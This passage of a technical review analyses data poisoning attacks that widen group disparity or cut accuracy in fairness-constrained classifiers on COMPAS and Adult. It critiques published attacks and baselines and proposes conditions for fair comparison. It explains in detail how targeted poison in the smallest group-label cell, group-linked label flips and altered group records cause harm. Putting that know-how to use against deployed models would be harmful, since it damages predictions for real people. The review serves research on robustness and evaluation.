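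One failed run without an attack probably explains why the baselines appear to improve the unconstrained model slightly. The model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.6 points without an attack, compared with about 1 under each baseline. A run that predicted positive for every case would have an accuracy of 39 per cent. One such run in 100, with the other 99 averaging 94.3 per cent, would explain both the mean of 93.7 per cent without an attack and the large standard deviation.

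A fairness constraint makes every attack more harmful. At δ = 0.01, the baselines reduce accuracy by 2.7 to 5.3 points, and sampling with Algorithm 2 reduces it by 20.4. Surprisingly, random flips do less damage here than random sampling, even though flips should introduce errors and random sampling keeps the original labels.

The fairness constraint also fails to protect the groups it is meant for. When the model is constrained to be exactly fair on the training data, sampling with Algorithm 2 raises the gap between groups on the test data to 0.53, while the baselines raise it to between 0.10 and 0.15. The unconstrained model's gap never exceeds 0.28, even under the labelling attack.

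The disparity term in the optimised attacks affects the gap more than accuracy. At δ = 0, the loss-only attack, which uses no group information, lowers accuracy slightly more than Algorithm 2 with either kind of attacker. Algorithm 2 roughly doubles the gap, from 0.27 to 0.53 with sampling and from 0.25 to 0.55 with labelling. It has a clear advantage in lowering accuracy at δ = 0.01, and at a budget of 0.2 it brings the fairness-constrained models close to the 61 per cent accuracy of a constant classifier.

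### How poison in a small cell works

Each combination of group and label is a cell. Most of Algorithm 2's poisoned points on COMPAS are in the smallest cell, the positive cases from the smaller racial group, which has about 152 clean points. If all 211 poisoned points were in that cell, they would make up 58 per cent of it.

An unconstrained model can make at most 211 errors on the poisoned points, out of 2,322 training points, and the rest of the data can outweigh them. Equalised odds instead compares error rates within cells. If the model gets every clean point in the smallest cell right and all the poison wrong, the error rate among the smaller group's positives is 58 per cent on the training data, and exact fairness requires the same rate among the larger group's positives. Post-processing can produce that rate by changing 58 per cent of the larger group's correct positive predictions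 to negative.

The test data contain no poison, so the model gets most of the smaller group's positives right. It gets 58 per cent of the larger group's positives wrong, which gives a gap of about 0.58. Since the larger group's positives are 31.8 per cent of the data, accuracy falls by about 0.58 × 31.8 = 18 points. The measured gap was 0.53 and the loss was 15.8 points.

The model could also meet the constraint by predicting positive more often for the smaller group, but that would reduce accuracy more. Changing a share q of that group's negative predictions to positive would misclassify the same share of its true negatives. Equalised odds would then require the same error rate among the larger group's negatives, and negatives make up 61 per cent of the clean data.

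Other results support this explanation. When Chang and colleagues trained an unconstrained model on data poisoned by Algorithm 2, its gap on the training data was 0.54, compared with 0.30 after random sampling. Post-processing then has to close this gap. The larger group lost more accuracy in the fairness-constrained models, while the smaller group lost more in the unconstrained model.

The same arithmetic accounts for the accuracy lost by enforcing exact fairness when there is no attack. The clean unconstrained model has a gap of 0.21 on COMPAS. Raising the error rate on the larger group's positives by that much would lower accuracy by 6.7 points, and post-processing lowered it by 6.3. On Adult, the calculated loss is 1.2 points and the measured loss is 1.6.

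The reductions method responds somewhat differently, because it can give the smallest cell more weight during training. At δ = 0.01, the model correctly classified about 20 per cent of Algorithm 2's poison, and nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 0.2. Because the model learns some of the poison, it needs fewer errors in the larger group to satisfy the constraint, which may be why its test gap of 0.37 is smaller than the 0.53 under post-processing. It also learns less from the clean data, and its accuracy on the clean training points drops as the budget grows.

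Chang and colleagues probably swapped the names of the two groups. They describe the larger group, with 3,175 records and 52 per cent positives, as white, but *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) lists the same number of records and share of positives for Black defendants, and 2,103 records for white defendants. If the names are swapped, the smallest cell contains white reoffenders, and most of the errors that the attack causes are predictions that Black reoffenders will not reoffend. The accuracy and gap figures are the same either way.

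### How general the mechanism is

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove a limit on how far poison can shift the error rate in a cell. They consider a fixed classifier and an attacker who controls a share α of the training distribution. If r is the cell's share of the clean data, the true positive rate in that group can change by at most

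α/((1 − α)r + α).

With added points, α = ε/(1 + ε), and the limit becomes ε/(r + ε). For the smallest cell in COMPAS, the limit is again 0.58. In Adult, the smallest cell, women with high incomes, holds 2.6 per cent of the clean data, which raises the limit to 0.79.

Blum and colleagues also show that the damage depends on which fairness constraint the model must satisfy. They let the learner randomise its predictions, as both methods in the COMPAS experiment do. Under demographic parity, the learner can then keep the extra accuracy loss roughly proportional to α. Under equal opportunity, which compares error rates only among positives, the loss can grow with √α. Under equalised odds, an attacker can sometimes force a loss that doesn't shrink towards zero as α does. This happens because the attacker can set both error rates of a very small group, and the learner must then match them in the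 larger group.

Chang and colleagues base their conclusion that fairness and robustness conflict on evidence about equalised odds, which in theory is one of the most fragile fairness constraints. *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* reports that the accuracy of the best randomised classifier is robust under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, which compares error rates only among negatives. The result does not cover equalised odds, which combines equal opportunity and predictive equality.

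In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove that when a learner must pick a single classifier from a fixed set, rather than randomise among several, an adversary can force an excess gap inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarer group, however much data the learner has. In some cases the resulting classifier is as accurate as possible, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

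The mechanism also needs a fairness constraint, because only that constraint makes the model copy errors from one group to the other. Chan and Tong attack models without one, so they must create disparity in other ways.

### Results on Adult

Adult's smallest cell is smaller than COMPAS's, so poison could in theory shift that cell's error rate further. But the larger group's positives make up only 16.5 per cent of Adult's clean data, about half their share in COMPAS, so raising their error rate lowers accuracy less. Among the fairness-constrained models, only random label flipping reduced accuracy more on Adult than on COMPAS.

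| Attack | Unconstrained | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 (0.07) | 94.3 (0.07) | 93.8 (0.04) | 92.7 (0.03) |
| Random sampling | 94.3 (0.07) | 94.3 (0.07) | 93.7 (0.03) | 92.3 (0.03) |
| Hard examples | 94.2 (0.08) | 94.1 (0.06) | 92.6 (0.04) | 90.8 (0.06) |
| Random label flipping | 93.3 (0.08) | 91.0 (0.10) | 89.2 (0.24) | 88.2 (0.24) |
| Sampling, loss only | 94.0 (0.06) | 93.1 (0.03) | 91.7 (0.12) | 89.6 (0.17) |
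| Sampling, Algorithm 2 | – | 92.5 (0.06) | 92.2 (0.07) | 90.1 (0.19) |
| Sampling, Algorithm 1 | – | 92.3 (0.05) | 92.3 (0.05) | 89.3 (0.14) |
| Labelling, loss only | 89.3 (0.06) | 87.2 (0.07) | 83.9 (0.21) | 84.6 (0.27) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 2 | – | 85.5 (0.18) | 80.9 (0.09) | 81.1 (0.09) |
| Labelling, Algorithm 1 | – | 87.5 (0.11) | 83.9 (0.23) | 84.6 (0.34) |

Random flips lower accuracy more than every sampling attack in all four columns. The difference from the best sampling attack in each column ranges from 0.7 points for the unconstrained model to 2.5 points at δ = 0.01. These differences are small but clear, since the standard deviations are at most 0.6 and each figure is an average of 50 runs.

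Chang and colleagues write that their attacks reduce accuracy more than label flipping, even when the attacker can only choose real points. They also say the attacks outperform the baselines on both datasets with both kinds of attacker. Their COMPAS figures support these claims, but on Adult only the labelling attacks beat random flips on accuracy.

A sampling attacker has less power than one who flips labels, so it is fairer to compare attacks of the same type. On Adult, the best labelling attack beats random flips by 4.0 points on the unconstrained model and by 5.5 to 8.3 on the fairness-constrained ones. The best sampling attack beats hard examples by 0.2 points on the unconstrained model and by 0.9 to 1.8 on the others. Optimisation therefore helped both attackers, but helped the sampling attacker very little.

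The disparity results are harder to rank. At δ = 0.01, random flips produce the largest gap in the column, 0.24, but labelling with Algorithm 1 produces nearly the same gap, 0.23. Labelling with Algorithm 2 produces a gap of only 0.09. This doesn't show that the attack failed, because the model's accuracy is 80.9 per cent, about the same as that of a constant classifier, which has no gap.

### Why random flips work so well on Adult

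Random flips corrupt a large share of the smallest cell, women with high incomes, even though the attacker does not target it. Women with low incomes make up 27.2 per cent of the pool, and flipping their labels moves them into this cell. For every 100 clean points, the attacker adds 10 flipped ones, of which 2.72 join the 2.6 clean points in the cell, so about 51 per cent of it is then flipped points. Among men labelled as having high incomes, 4.5 flipped points join 16.5 clean ones, so the share is only 21 per cent.

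If the model gets the flipped points wrong, it must also get about 38 per cent of the genuine male positives wrong to equalise the two error rates on the training data. This would produce a gap of 0.38 on clean test data. The measured gap of 0.24 is smaller, perhaps because the model also changes some of its predictions for women. If all of the measured gap came from errors on men with high incomes, accuracy would fall by 0.24 × 16.5 = 4.0 points, close to the measured loss of about 4.5.

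A sampling attacker can only add real high-income women to that cell, and the pool holds about 1,180 of them, or 7.7 per cent of the clean set. A budget of 0.1 calls for 1,538 points, so Algorithm 2 runs out of points. The appendix specifies that it picks each point at most once, though the published pseudocode does not specify this. Chang and colleagues use this shortage to explain why the attack's effect fluctuates as the budget grows.

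The useful supply is probably even smaller. The easy part of the pool has the same make-up as the clean set, so it contains about 570 of these women. A model would tend to classify them correctly, so adding them would lower the cell's error rate. Only the other 610 or so are hard examples, enough for a budget of 0.04. This fits the paper's finding that the gap on the poisoned training data rose quickly up to a budget of about 0.05 and then fell.

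The shortage doesn't fully explain the weaker attack, because those 610 women would still make up 60 per cent of the cell, more than the 51 per cent from random flips. The attack may also be weaker because the rest of the budget goes largely to men with positive labels, which would raise the error rate among male positives and leave a smaller gap for the constraint to close. The sampling attacks might therefore have beaten random flips at a budget of 0.05, so the ranking at 0.1 may not hold at smaller budgets.

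### How the filtering shaped the COMPAS results

Most examples in the COMPAS pool are hard, although the paper describes the sampling attacker as effectively adding clean data in a biased way. Moving these hard examples from the clean set to the pool made the fairness-constrained models easier to attack. The reasons below follow from published figures, though Chang and colleagues don't derive them.

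Filtering shrank the smallest cell, white reoffenders. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* counts 822 of them among the 5,278 records, or 15.6 per cent. About 590 were among the hard examples, which reduced the cell to 7.2 per cent of the clean set. At a budget of 0.1, Blum and colleagues' limit on the shift in the cell's error rate rose from 0.39 to 0.58.

Including the hard examples also supplied the attacker with poison. The pool contains about 630 points from the smallest cell, nearly all of them hard, which is almost three times Algorithm 2's budget of 211. Without the hard examples, the pool would have 528 points, with only about 38 from that cell, too few for the sampling attack to have worked as it did.

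Lastly, filtering increased the accuracy lost with each changed prediction. On the unfiltered records, logistic regression reached 66.8 per cent accuracy, and its error rates imply that about 68 per cent of its positive predictions for the larger group were right. Changing one of these to negative would lose a correct prediction about two thirds of the time and gain one otherwise, an average net loss of 0.37 correct predictions. On the filtered data the loss is close to 1. Post-processing for equalised odds lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points on the unfiltered records, compared with 6.3 on the clean filtered set.

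### What the attack pool explains

The pool also changes what the baselines measure. Random sampling on COMPAS mostly injects hard examples, and random flipping often gives those examples the label the model already predicts. For every 100 clean points, the smallest cell has 7.2 and random sampling adds 2.39, so injected points make up about a quarter of the cell (2.39 of 9.59).

The small-cell calculation can be repeated for each baseline. It assumes the model classifies every clean point correctly and misclassifies five sixths of the hard examples on COMPAS and all of them on Adult. It also assumes the model restores equality only by misclassifying some of the larger group's positives. The columns for the two cells give the share of each cell's training points that are injected and misclassified. The measured results are for δ = 0, and accuracy losses are relative to the same model trained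 without poison.

| Attack | Smallest cell | Larger group's positives | Gap: calculated | Gap: measured | Points lost: calculated | Points lost: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, random sampling | 20% | 6% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| COMPAS, hard examples | 23% | 7% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| COMPAS, random flips | 9% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, sampling with Algorithm 2 | 58% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 18.5 | 15.8 |
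| Adult, random sampling | 7% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adult, hard examples | 32% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Adult, random flips | 50% | 19% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

The shares for random flips on Adult are slightly lower than those given earlier because some of the flips correct hard examples. The measured gaps include some sampling error, since they were 0.07 on COMPAS and 0.03 on Adult even without poison.

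The calculation puts the seven accuracy losses in the right order, although two of the measured ones are almost equal. It explains why random flips lowered accuracy less than random sampling did on COMPAS but much more on Adult. It also explains why random sampling, which should be harmless if the pool matches the clean data, lowered the accuracy of the fairness-constrained models by several points on COMPAS and almost not at all on Adult. But the explanation is post hoc, and the share of misclassified hard examples on COMPAS is only an estimate.

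It can't explain the results for the unconstrained COMPAS model. Hard examples left that model at 94.2 per cent and the loss-only sampling attack lowered it to 87.6, although both inject mostly points that the model misclassifies. Under the same assumption, the model would misclassify about 176 of the 211 random hard examples, so the number of misclassified points hardly differs between the two methods. The damage must therefore depend on which hard points the attacker chose. This is the experiment's best evidence that selection matters, though a simple ranking by loss might have chosen much the same points. On Adult, the two methods differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

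### How to check the explanation

A direct test would repeat the COMPAS experiment with the hard examples left out of the pool. This wouldn't require a new dataset, because the data Chang and colleagues released with their code keep the hard examples separate from the attack points drawn from the clean distribution.

If the explanation is right, random sampling should then have almost no effect on any of the four models. Random flips should do more damage than before, because nearly all of them would contradict the model. By the same calculation as in the table, they would raise the gap at δ = 0 to about 0.25 and lower accuracy by about 8 points instead of 3. The sampling attacks should lose most of their effect on the fairness-constrained models, and random flips might beat them on COMPAS as well.

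A second test would keep the original pool but add a baseline that draws 211 hard examples at random from the smallest cell. This attacker needs one reference model and must know which cell is smallest, but does not optimise anything further. The calculation gives a loss of about 15 points at δ = 0, almost as much as the 15.8 from sampling with Algorithm 2. If the measured loss were that large, nearly all of Algorithm 2's advantage over the published baselines would come from its choice of cell.

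## Other attacks on group disparity and their baselines

In Chang and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, the largest gaps arose because a fairness constraint made the model copy errors from one group to the other. Most other attacks on disparity target unconstrained models. The attacker then has to make the model rely on group membership or correlated features, which a simple kind of label flipping can do.

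### Flipping labels by group

The advantaged group is the one with the higher share of positive labels. In group-linked flipping, the attacker randomly draws negative cases from the advantaged group and positive cases from the disadvantaged group, then adds copies with the opposite labels, so the added points are all positive in the advantaged group and all negative in the disadvantaged group. The attacker needs to know each point's group and label but doesn't need a model.

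In logistic regression, all these points push the coefficient for group membership in the same direction. The pushes from uniform flips largely cancel out.

In the earlier example of two equal groups with the same mix of cases, a flexible model given each person's group is 84 per cent accurate and has no gap before poisoning. Adding uniformly flipped copies changes none of its predictions until the budget reaches 1. But at a budget of about 0.45, group-linked copies make it predict positive for everyone in group A and negative for everyone in group B, so both gaps are 1.

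Accuracy is then only 50 per cent, which a developer would probably notice. The earlier, smaller attack on group B's positive labels is harder to spot because it lowers accuracy by just two points. It needs a budget of about 0.09 if the attacker adds flipped copies.

None of the attack papers below reports this baseline in its plain form, though two come close.

### Moving points to widen the gap

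Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, use gradient ascent on the features of the poison. Their attacker maximises

Σ loss(x, positive) over the disadvantaged group + λ Σ loss(x, negative) over the advantaged group,

where both sums run over validation points and λ corrects for the difference in group size. The labels in this objective are the opposite of the predictions the attacker wants. Raising the loss therefore pushes the model to reject disadvantaged people and accept advantaged ones, whatever their true labels.

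The attacker takes random real points, flips their labels, and then moves the points within the range of the clean features. Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on 6,167 COMPAS records. Their plots show wider gaps between groups and a more modest loss of accuracy. An attacker who knew only the data distribution, and used a surrogate model, got erratic results and large drops in accuracy once the poison exceeded about 20 per cent. Poison made for logistic regression also worked on SVMs and naive Bayes, but less well on decision trees and random forests.

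The paper compares its attack only with an attack on accuracy, which widened the gap much less. This shows that the choice of objective matters, but it doesn't show whether the gradient search does. Reporting the gap before the search's first step, ideally with group-linked flips as the starting points, would have tested that.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, also move points by gradient ascent. Their influence attack maximises the ordinary loss plus the covariance between group membership and the signed distance to the decision boundary. This covariance is high when the model gives the advantaged group higher scores on average. The attacker optimises two points, a positive one from the advantaged group and a negative one from the disadvantaged group, and fills the budget with copies of them.

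With gender as the protected attribute, they tested budgets of up to 1 on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a drug use survey. The influence attack widened the gaps more than an accuracy attack or a version using Solans and colleagues' objective. But they calculated the attacker's objective on the test set and again included no baseline with simple flips.

### Anchoring attacks

Mehrabi and colleagues propose a second attack, called anchoring, that needs no gradients. The attacker picks a negative target from the advantaged group and a positive target from the disadvantaged group, then places poisoned points within a distance τ of each target and gives them the opposite label to that target. The targets are chosen at random in one version, and in the other the attacker picks those with the most neighbours of the same group and label.

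The experiments set τ to 0, so the poison consisted of copies of the two targets with flipped labels, apart from any changes needed to get past an outlier filter. This is group-linked flipping with the whole budget spent on two points. In most cases it beat the attack based on Solans and colleagues' objective, even though that attack used gradient search.

Concentrating the flips probably makes the attack less reliable, because the outcome depends on which two points the attacker happens to draw. The concentrated attack should also work poorly on models that learn local rules. A thousand copies of one person may change a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions only for very similar people, while the same number of flips spread over the group could change predictions throughout it.

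### The naive Bayes argument

Chan and Tong build their attack around points whose label equals the group indicator, which is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged one. They justify it with a theorem about naive Bayes, a classifier that gives each label a score by multiplying three factors:

- how common the label is in the training data
- how common the person's group is among points with that label
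- how common each of the person's other features is among points with that label.

The classifier then predicts the label with the higher score. The attacker adds points that have random features and labels matching their group, in numbers that make the two labels equally common. This makes the first factor the same for both labels. As the attacker adds more points, the random features make the third factor nearly equal for both labels too, while the second increasingly favours the label that matches the group, until the group determines every prediction.

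The theorem does not limit the number of added points. To see how many might be needed, suppose there are 1,000 clean points, 250 for each combination of group and label, with three yes/no features that each occur in 80 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives. For a disadvantaged person with all three features, the features favour a positive prediction by 64 to 1. With a budget of ε, group membership favours a negative prediction by 1 + 2ε to 1.

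| Budget | Features, for positive | Group, for negative | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Positive |
| 0.1 | 39 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | Positive |
| 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Positive |
| 2 | 3.4 to 1 | 5 to 1 | Negative |

The budget must exceed about 1.6 before the model predicts purely by group. At a budget of 0.1, the attack changes no predictions, including those for people with one or two of the features. The theorem therefore shows that the attack works with a large enough budget, but does not show that it works with a realistic one.

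### From the theorem to the attack

Chan and Tong replace the random features with real ones, which are more efficient. Their Proportional Fairness Attack (PFA) adds poison in batches:

1. Train a surrogate model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Choose the group for the next batch with a formula that estimates which choice would increase disparity more.
3. Find real people in that group for whom the surrogate predicts the opposite of the group indicator.
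4. Add a random sample of them, with labels that match the group.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Most of these points are probably group-linked flips. But some are hard examples that the surrogate misclassified, so the attacker assigns the label they already had and adds them unchanged.

The attack builds 100 candidate datasets in this way, trains a model on each and keeps the one with the best score. It is therefore a search guided by measured damage rather than a pure heuristic. The score adds the relative changes in disparity and accuracy, weighted equally when accuracy falls. But the clean gap is usually small, so its relative change can be huge, and in practice the search mostly selects for disparity. If the average gap rises from 0.2 to 1 and accuracy falls from 70 to 50 per cent, the score gains 4 for disparity and loses only 0.29 for accuracy.

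### Comparison across four models

Chan and Tong compare PFA with the two anchoring attacks on the three datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues used. They also give each anchoring attack 100 candidates and select among them by either accuracy or disparity. The table shows changes at a budget of 1, averaged over the datasets, for PFA and the strongest competing attack, random anchoring with selection by disparity.

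| Model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: equalised-odds gap | PFA: accuracy | PFA: equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.08 | +0.37 | −0.41 | +0.68 |
| Logistic regression | −0.11 | +0.49 | −0.25 | +0.81 |
| Decision tree | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.24 | +0.76 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.16 | +0.41 |

PFA widens the gap more on every model, and the difference is largest on decision trees. In four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the gap reaches its maximum of 1.

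PFA also lowers accuracy about three times as much as earlier attacks on average, although the abstract describes its effect on accuracy as comparable or only slightly worse. For logistic regression on COMPAS, random anchoring raised the gap by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while PFA raised the gap by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed might prefer anchoring in that case.

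Some of these accuracy losses are hard to explain. A model that used group membership as its prediction would be right for about 51 per cent of the COMPAS training points. If the poisoned models did this, losses of 28 to 42 points on three of the four models would imply clean accuracies of 79 to 93 per cent, but logistic regression usually reaches about 67 per cent on unfiltered COMPAS data. Either the clean models were unusually accurate or the poisoned ones made many errors beyond those that come from predicting the group.

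The search over candidates has a large effect. Random anchoring raised the gap by an average of 0.08 over the twelve combinations when its candidates were chosen by accuracy, and by 0.25 when they were chosen by disparity, with the attack otherwise the same. The non-random version gained nothing from the choice, presumably because it picks the same targets every time, so all its candidates are identical. Chan and Tong describe only a single train-test split, so it is unclear whether they chose the candidates on the points used for the reported results. If they did, the reported gaps are too high.

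PFA's advantage on trees and nearest neighbours might also come simply from spreading the flips over many people, which random group-linked flips would do too. Chan and Tong tested something close to this baseline by replacing the surrogate's predictions in step 3 with true labels, so that every added point was a group-linked flip of a randomly chosen person. On naive Bayes, this version did about as well as the full attack at small budgets, and the full attack did better only as the budget grew. Both versions still chose the group for each batch and searched over candidates, so the test doesn't show how well a single random draw would do.

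### Sampling, flipping and changing features

Van and colleagues return to models trained under a fairness constraint. Their attacker scores each candidate by

α × (its loss) + (1 − α) × γ × (the gap with the candidate added to the clean data and the poison so far),

where α sets the balance between accuracy and disparity, and γ puts the two on the same scale. Chang and colleagues instead calculate the gap as if the whole budget were copies of the candidate. Van and colleagues also train the attacker's model on clean data for 2,000 steps before choosing any poison, and replace the gap with a smoother approximation.

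The attack has three versions. One selects real points, another can also select points with flipped labels, and the third can select points with one yes/no feature changed. The table gives results for an SVM trained by the reductions method, with δ = 0.1, on COMPAS with 211 added points. All three versions use α = 0, which targets disparity alone. Each figure is an average of five runs, and each gap is the one the victim's constraint limits.

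| Attack | Equalised odds: accuracy | Equalised odds: gap | Demographic parity: accuracy | Demographic parity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.103 | 86.7% | 0.169 |
| Random sampling | 93.0% | 0.105 | 83.9% | 0.155 |
| Random label flipping | 93.1% | 0.066 | 85.2% | 0.166 |
| Hard examples | 90.8% | 0.082 | 85.9% | 0.181 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.8% | 0.081 | 85.5% | 0.186 |
| Aiming for a bad model | 89.1% | 0.137 | 87.5% | 0.214 |
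| Min–max | 88.7% | 0.125 | 87.0% | 0.204 |
| New attack, sampling | 84.7% | 0.148 | 82.9% | 0.168 |
| New attack, flipping | 84.1% | 0.144 | 82.2% | 0.185 |
| New attack, feature changes | 90.6% | 0.200 | 85.3% | 0.219 |

Under equalised odds, all three new attacks widen the gap more than every baseline. Under demographic parity, the sampling version has no effect on the gap, and hard examples widen it slightly more. Two older attacks on accuracy, which can change features freely, also widen it more than the sampling and flipping versions do. Van and colleagues report significance tests for disparity under equalised odds and for accuracy under demographic parity, but not for disparity under demographic parity, where the evidence for the new attacks is weakest.

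Their comparison with Chang and colleagues may also be uneven. The update rule they describe for that attack comes from Algorithm 1, which gives disparity little weight. With exact fairness, their rerun of the sampling attack produced a gap of 0.16, and the new attacks reached at most 0.20. Algorithm 2, which had produced a gap of 0.53 on logistic regression, would have been the better baseline for an attack on disparity.

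Random label flipping in this experiment is uniform and lowers the equalised-odds gap from 0.103 to 0.066, so it is easy to beat on disparity. Group-linked flips would have been a more demanding test of the flipping version, since both attackers have the same power.

### Changing the recorded group

An attacker can also change some people's recorded groups without changing their labels. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) studies a victim whose model doesn't use group membership as an input but must have equal error rates among positives in both groups. Changing the recorded groups doesn't affect the model's accuracy on the training data, only whether the model appears fair.

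The attacker starts with the most accurate unconstrained model and changes just enough entries to make it look fair. Training under the constraint may then select this model. Let P and Q be the numbers of positive cases in the first group that the model gets wrong and right, and let R and S be the same numbers for the second group. The minimum number of changes is

|PS − QR| / max(P + R, Q + S).

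In the 300-point example from the start of the report, the model misclassifies 10 of group A's 100 positives and 8 of group B's 20. The formula gives 600/102, about six changes. If the attacker records six of group B's misclassified positives as members of group A, the apparent error rates become 16 out of 106 and 2 out of 14, or about 15 and 14 per cent. The real difference is still 30 percentage points. Six changes are 2 per cent of the data, and fewer would be enough if group B had fewer positives.

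Jo and colleagues tested the attack on 6,000 synthetic points, changing the group labels of 3.2 per cent of them in place. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.19. The gap here is the largest difference between one group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The table shows accuracy, with the gap in brackets, for three fair training methods, the last two of which are meant to withstand corrupted data.

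| Attack | Fairness constraints | Err-Tol | FR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (0.05) | 0.81 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.03) |
| Random label flips | 0.77 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.02) |
| Random group flips | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.04) |
| Random flips of both | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.88 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.03) |
| Adversarial sampling | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.03) | 0.77 (0.02) |
| Optimised group flips | 0.85 (0.14) | 0.88 (0.19) | 0.82 (0.08) |

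The optimised attack raises accuracy because it undoes the constraint, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement. On two of the methods, the attack widens the gap far more than any baseline does, but on Err-Tol, randomly flipping both label and group widens it just as much.

Err-Tol relaxes its fairness limit to allow for a known amount of poison. Random group flips make the groups' error rates look more alike, so the unconstrained model may fit within the relaxed limit. With only random label flips as a baseline, the optimised attack would have appeared to widen Err-Tol's gap from 0.03 to 0.19. Random group flips, which change group membership as the optimised attack does, account for nearly all of that increase.

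Chang and colleagues' adversarial sampling made the models slightly fairer on the synthetic data, although it produced very large gaps on COMPAS. This may be because the synthetic data didn't have many hard examples from one small cell. The victim models also couldn't use group membership as a feature.

### Attacks and retests from 2026

In *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) retested the attacks of Solans and colleagues and Jo and colleagues on five datasets. Neither had a statistically significant effect on unconstrained logistic regression, but both harmed models trained under a demographic parity constraint. Under the gradient attack, a model that limits the covariance between group and distance to the decision boundary became less fair without losing accuracy, while one that constrains the predicted probabilities stayed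 fairer but lost some accuracy. The attack on recorded groups did the most harm when the constraint was tight.

The result for unconstrained models conflicts with the findings of Solans and colleagues, but is weaker evidence than it seems. The thesis describes a Wilcoxon test on paired results from five folds of the data. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test could never reach the usual 5 per cent level on a single dataset. The budgets were also at most 15 per cent. The attack of Jo and colleagues cannot affect an unconstrained model that doesn't use the group as a feature.

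*Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes two attacks on disparity in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. EAB-FL finds parameters that the model hardly needs and uses them to introduce bias while keeping overall accuracy high. The other attack, by Kasyap and colleagues, increased disparity by 90 per cent at its strongest setting. Because EAB-FL manipulates the model directly, flipping labels by group in one party's data would be a much weaker attack. Outperforming that baseline wouldn't show that EAB-FL's optimisation was necessary.

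### Theory of fair learning from poisoned data

The impossibility result of Konstantinov and Lampert, described in the previous section, holds even though their adversary can corrupt only randomly selected points, whereas the attacker in Jo and colleagues can choose which points to corrupt.

An example shows why a learner that can't randomise its predictions is so fragile. Suppose two groups of equal size each consist half of cases with η = 0.9 and half of cases with η = 0.1, and the model must satisfy demographic parity exactly. Predicting positive only for the first kind of case gives both groups a positive rate of 50 per cent and is 90 per cent accurate. An attacker with a budget of about 0.01 adds cases of the first kind to group B, so that they make up 51 per cent of it. The same classifier then has positive rates of 50 and 51 per cent, which breaks the constraint. The only fixed rules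 that still satisfy it predict the same label for everyone and are 50 per cent accurate.

A randomised classifier can predict positive for 98 per cent of the first kind of case in group B and negative for the rest. This restores parity and lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. (Allowing a gap of 0.01 would also solve the problem in this example.)

*Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* proves the general version. Without a fairness constraint, a small amount of malicious noise can only slightly change the accuracy of the best fixed classifier. This guarantee fails when the classifier must also be fair, but randomisation restores it for the constraints mentioned earlier. The best randomised classifier needs random predictions on at most one data point, much like the single kind of case in the example. Blum and colleagues similarly avoid the impossibility result by mixing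 an ordinary classifier's predictions with random ones.

Randomisation also helps without a fairness constraint. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner that randomises its predictions can reduce its error to about half the limit that Kearns and Li found for fixed predictions. At a budget of 0.1, that reduced error is roughly 5 per cent. In Kearns and Li's four-point example, the learner would predict at random on the two disputed points and get half of those cases wrong, instead of risking an error on all of them.

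## How to test whether an optimised attack is stronger

In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues listed fair comparison among the open problems of poisoning research, because experimental settings varied so much between studies. Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections are uneven in at least one way. A fair test measures how much more damage an optimised attack does than the best simple attack under the same conditions, and rules out chance and a longer search as explanations for the difference.

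### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each of these conditions prevents a particular error:

1. Both attackers can change the same things. If only one controls the features, that freedom may account for the extra damage.
2. Both use the same number of poisoned points on the same clean set, and both either add or replace them. Otherwise one attack may simply be larger.
3. Both draw on the same attack pool, and the researchers report how it differs from the clean set. On COMPAS, the make-up of the pool probably explains much of what looked like the effect of the attacks.
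4. Both know the same things about the victim's data, model and training. An attacker who alone sees the test set can aim at its particular points.
5. All the poison consists of valid inputs, such as images with real pixel values. Gradient Cancelling did little harm on CIFAR-10 under that restriction.
6. The comparison includes the strongest simple baseline. Almost any attack can beat a weak one.
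7. The victim trains from scratch on the finished poison, with new random starting parameters. Without this step, an attack may work only on the attacker's own copy of the model or in one particular training run.
8. The researchers choose all settings on validation data and use the test set only for the final result. Otherwise they may pick a version that was merely lucky on the test points.

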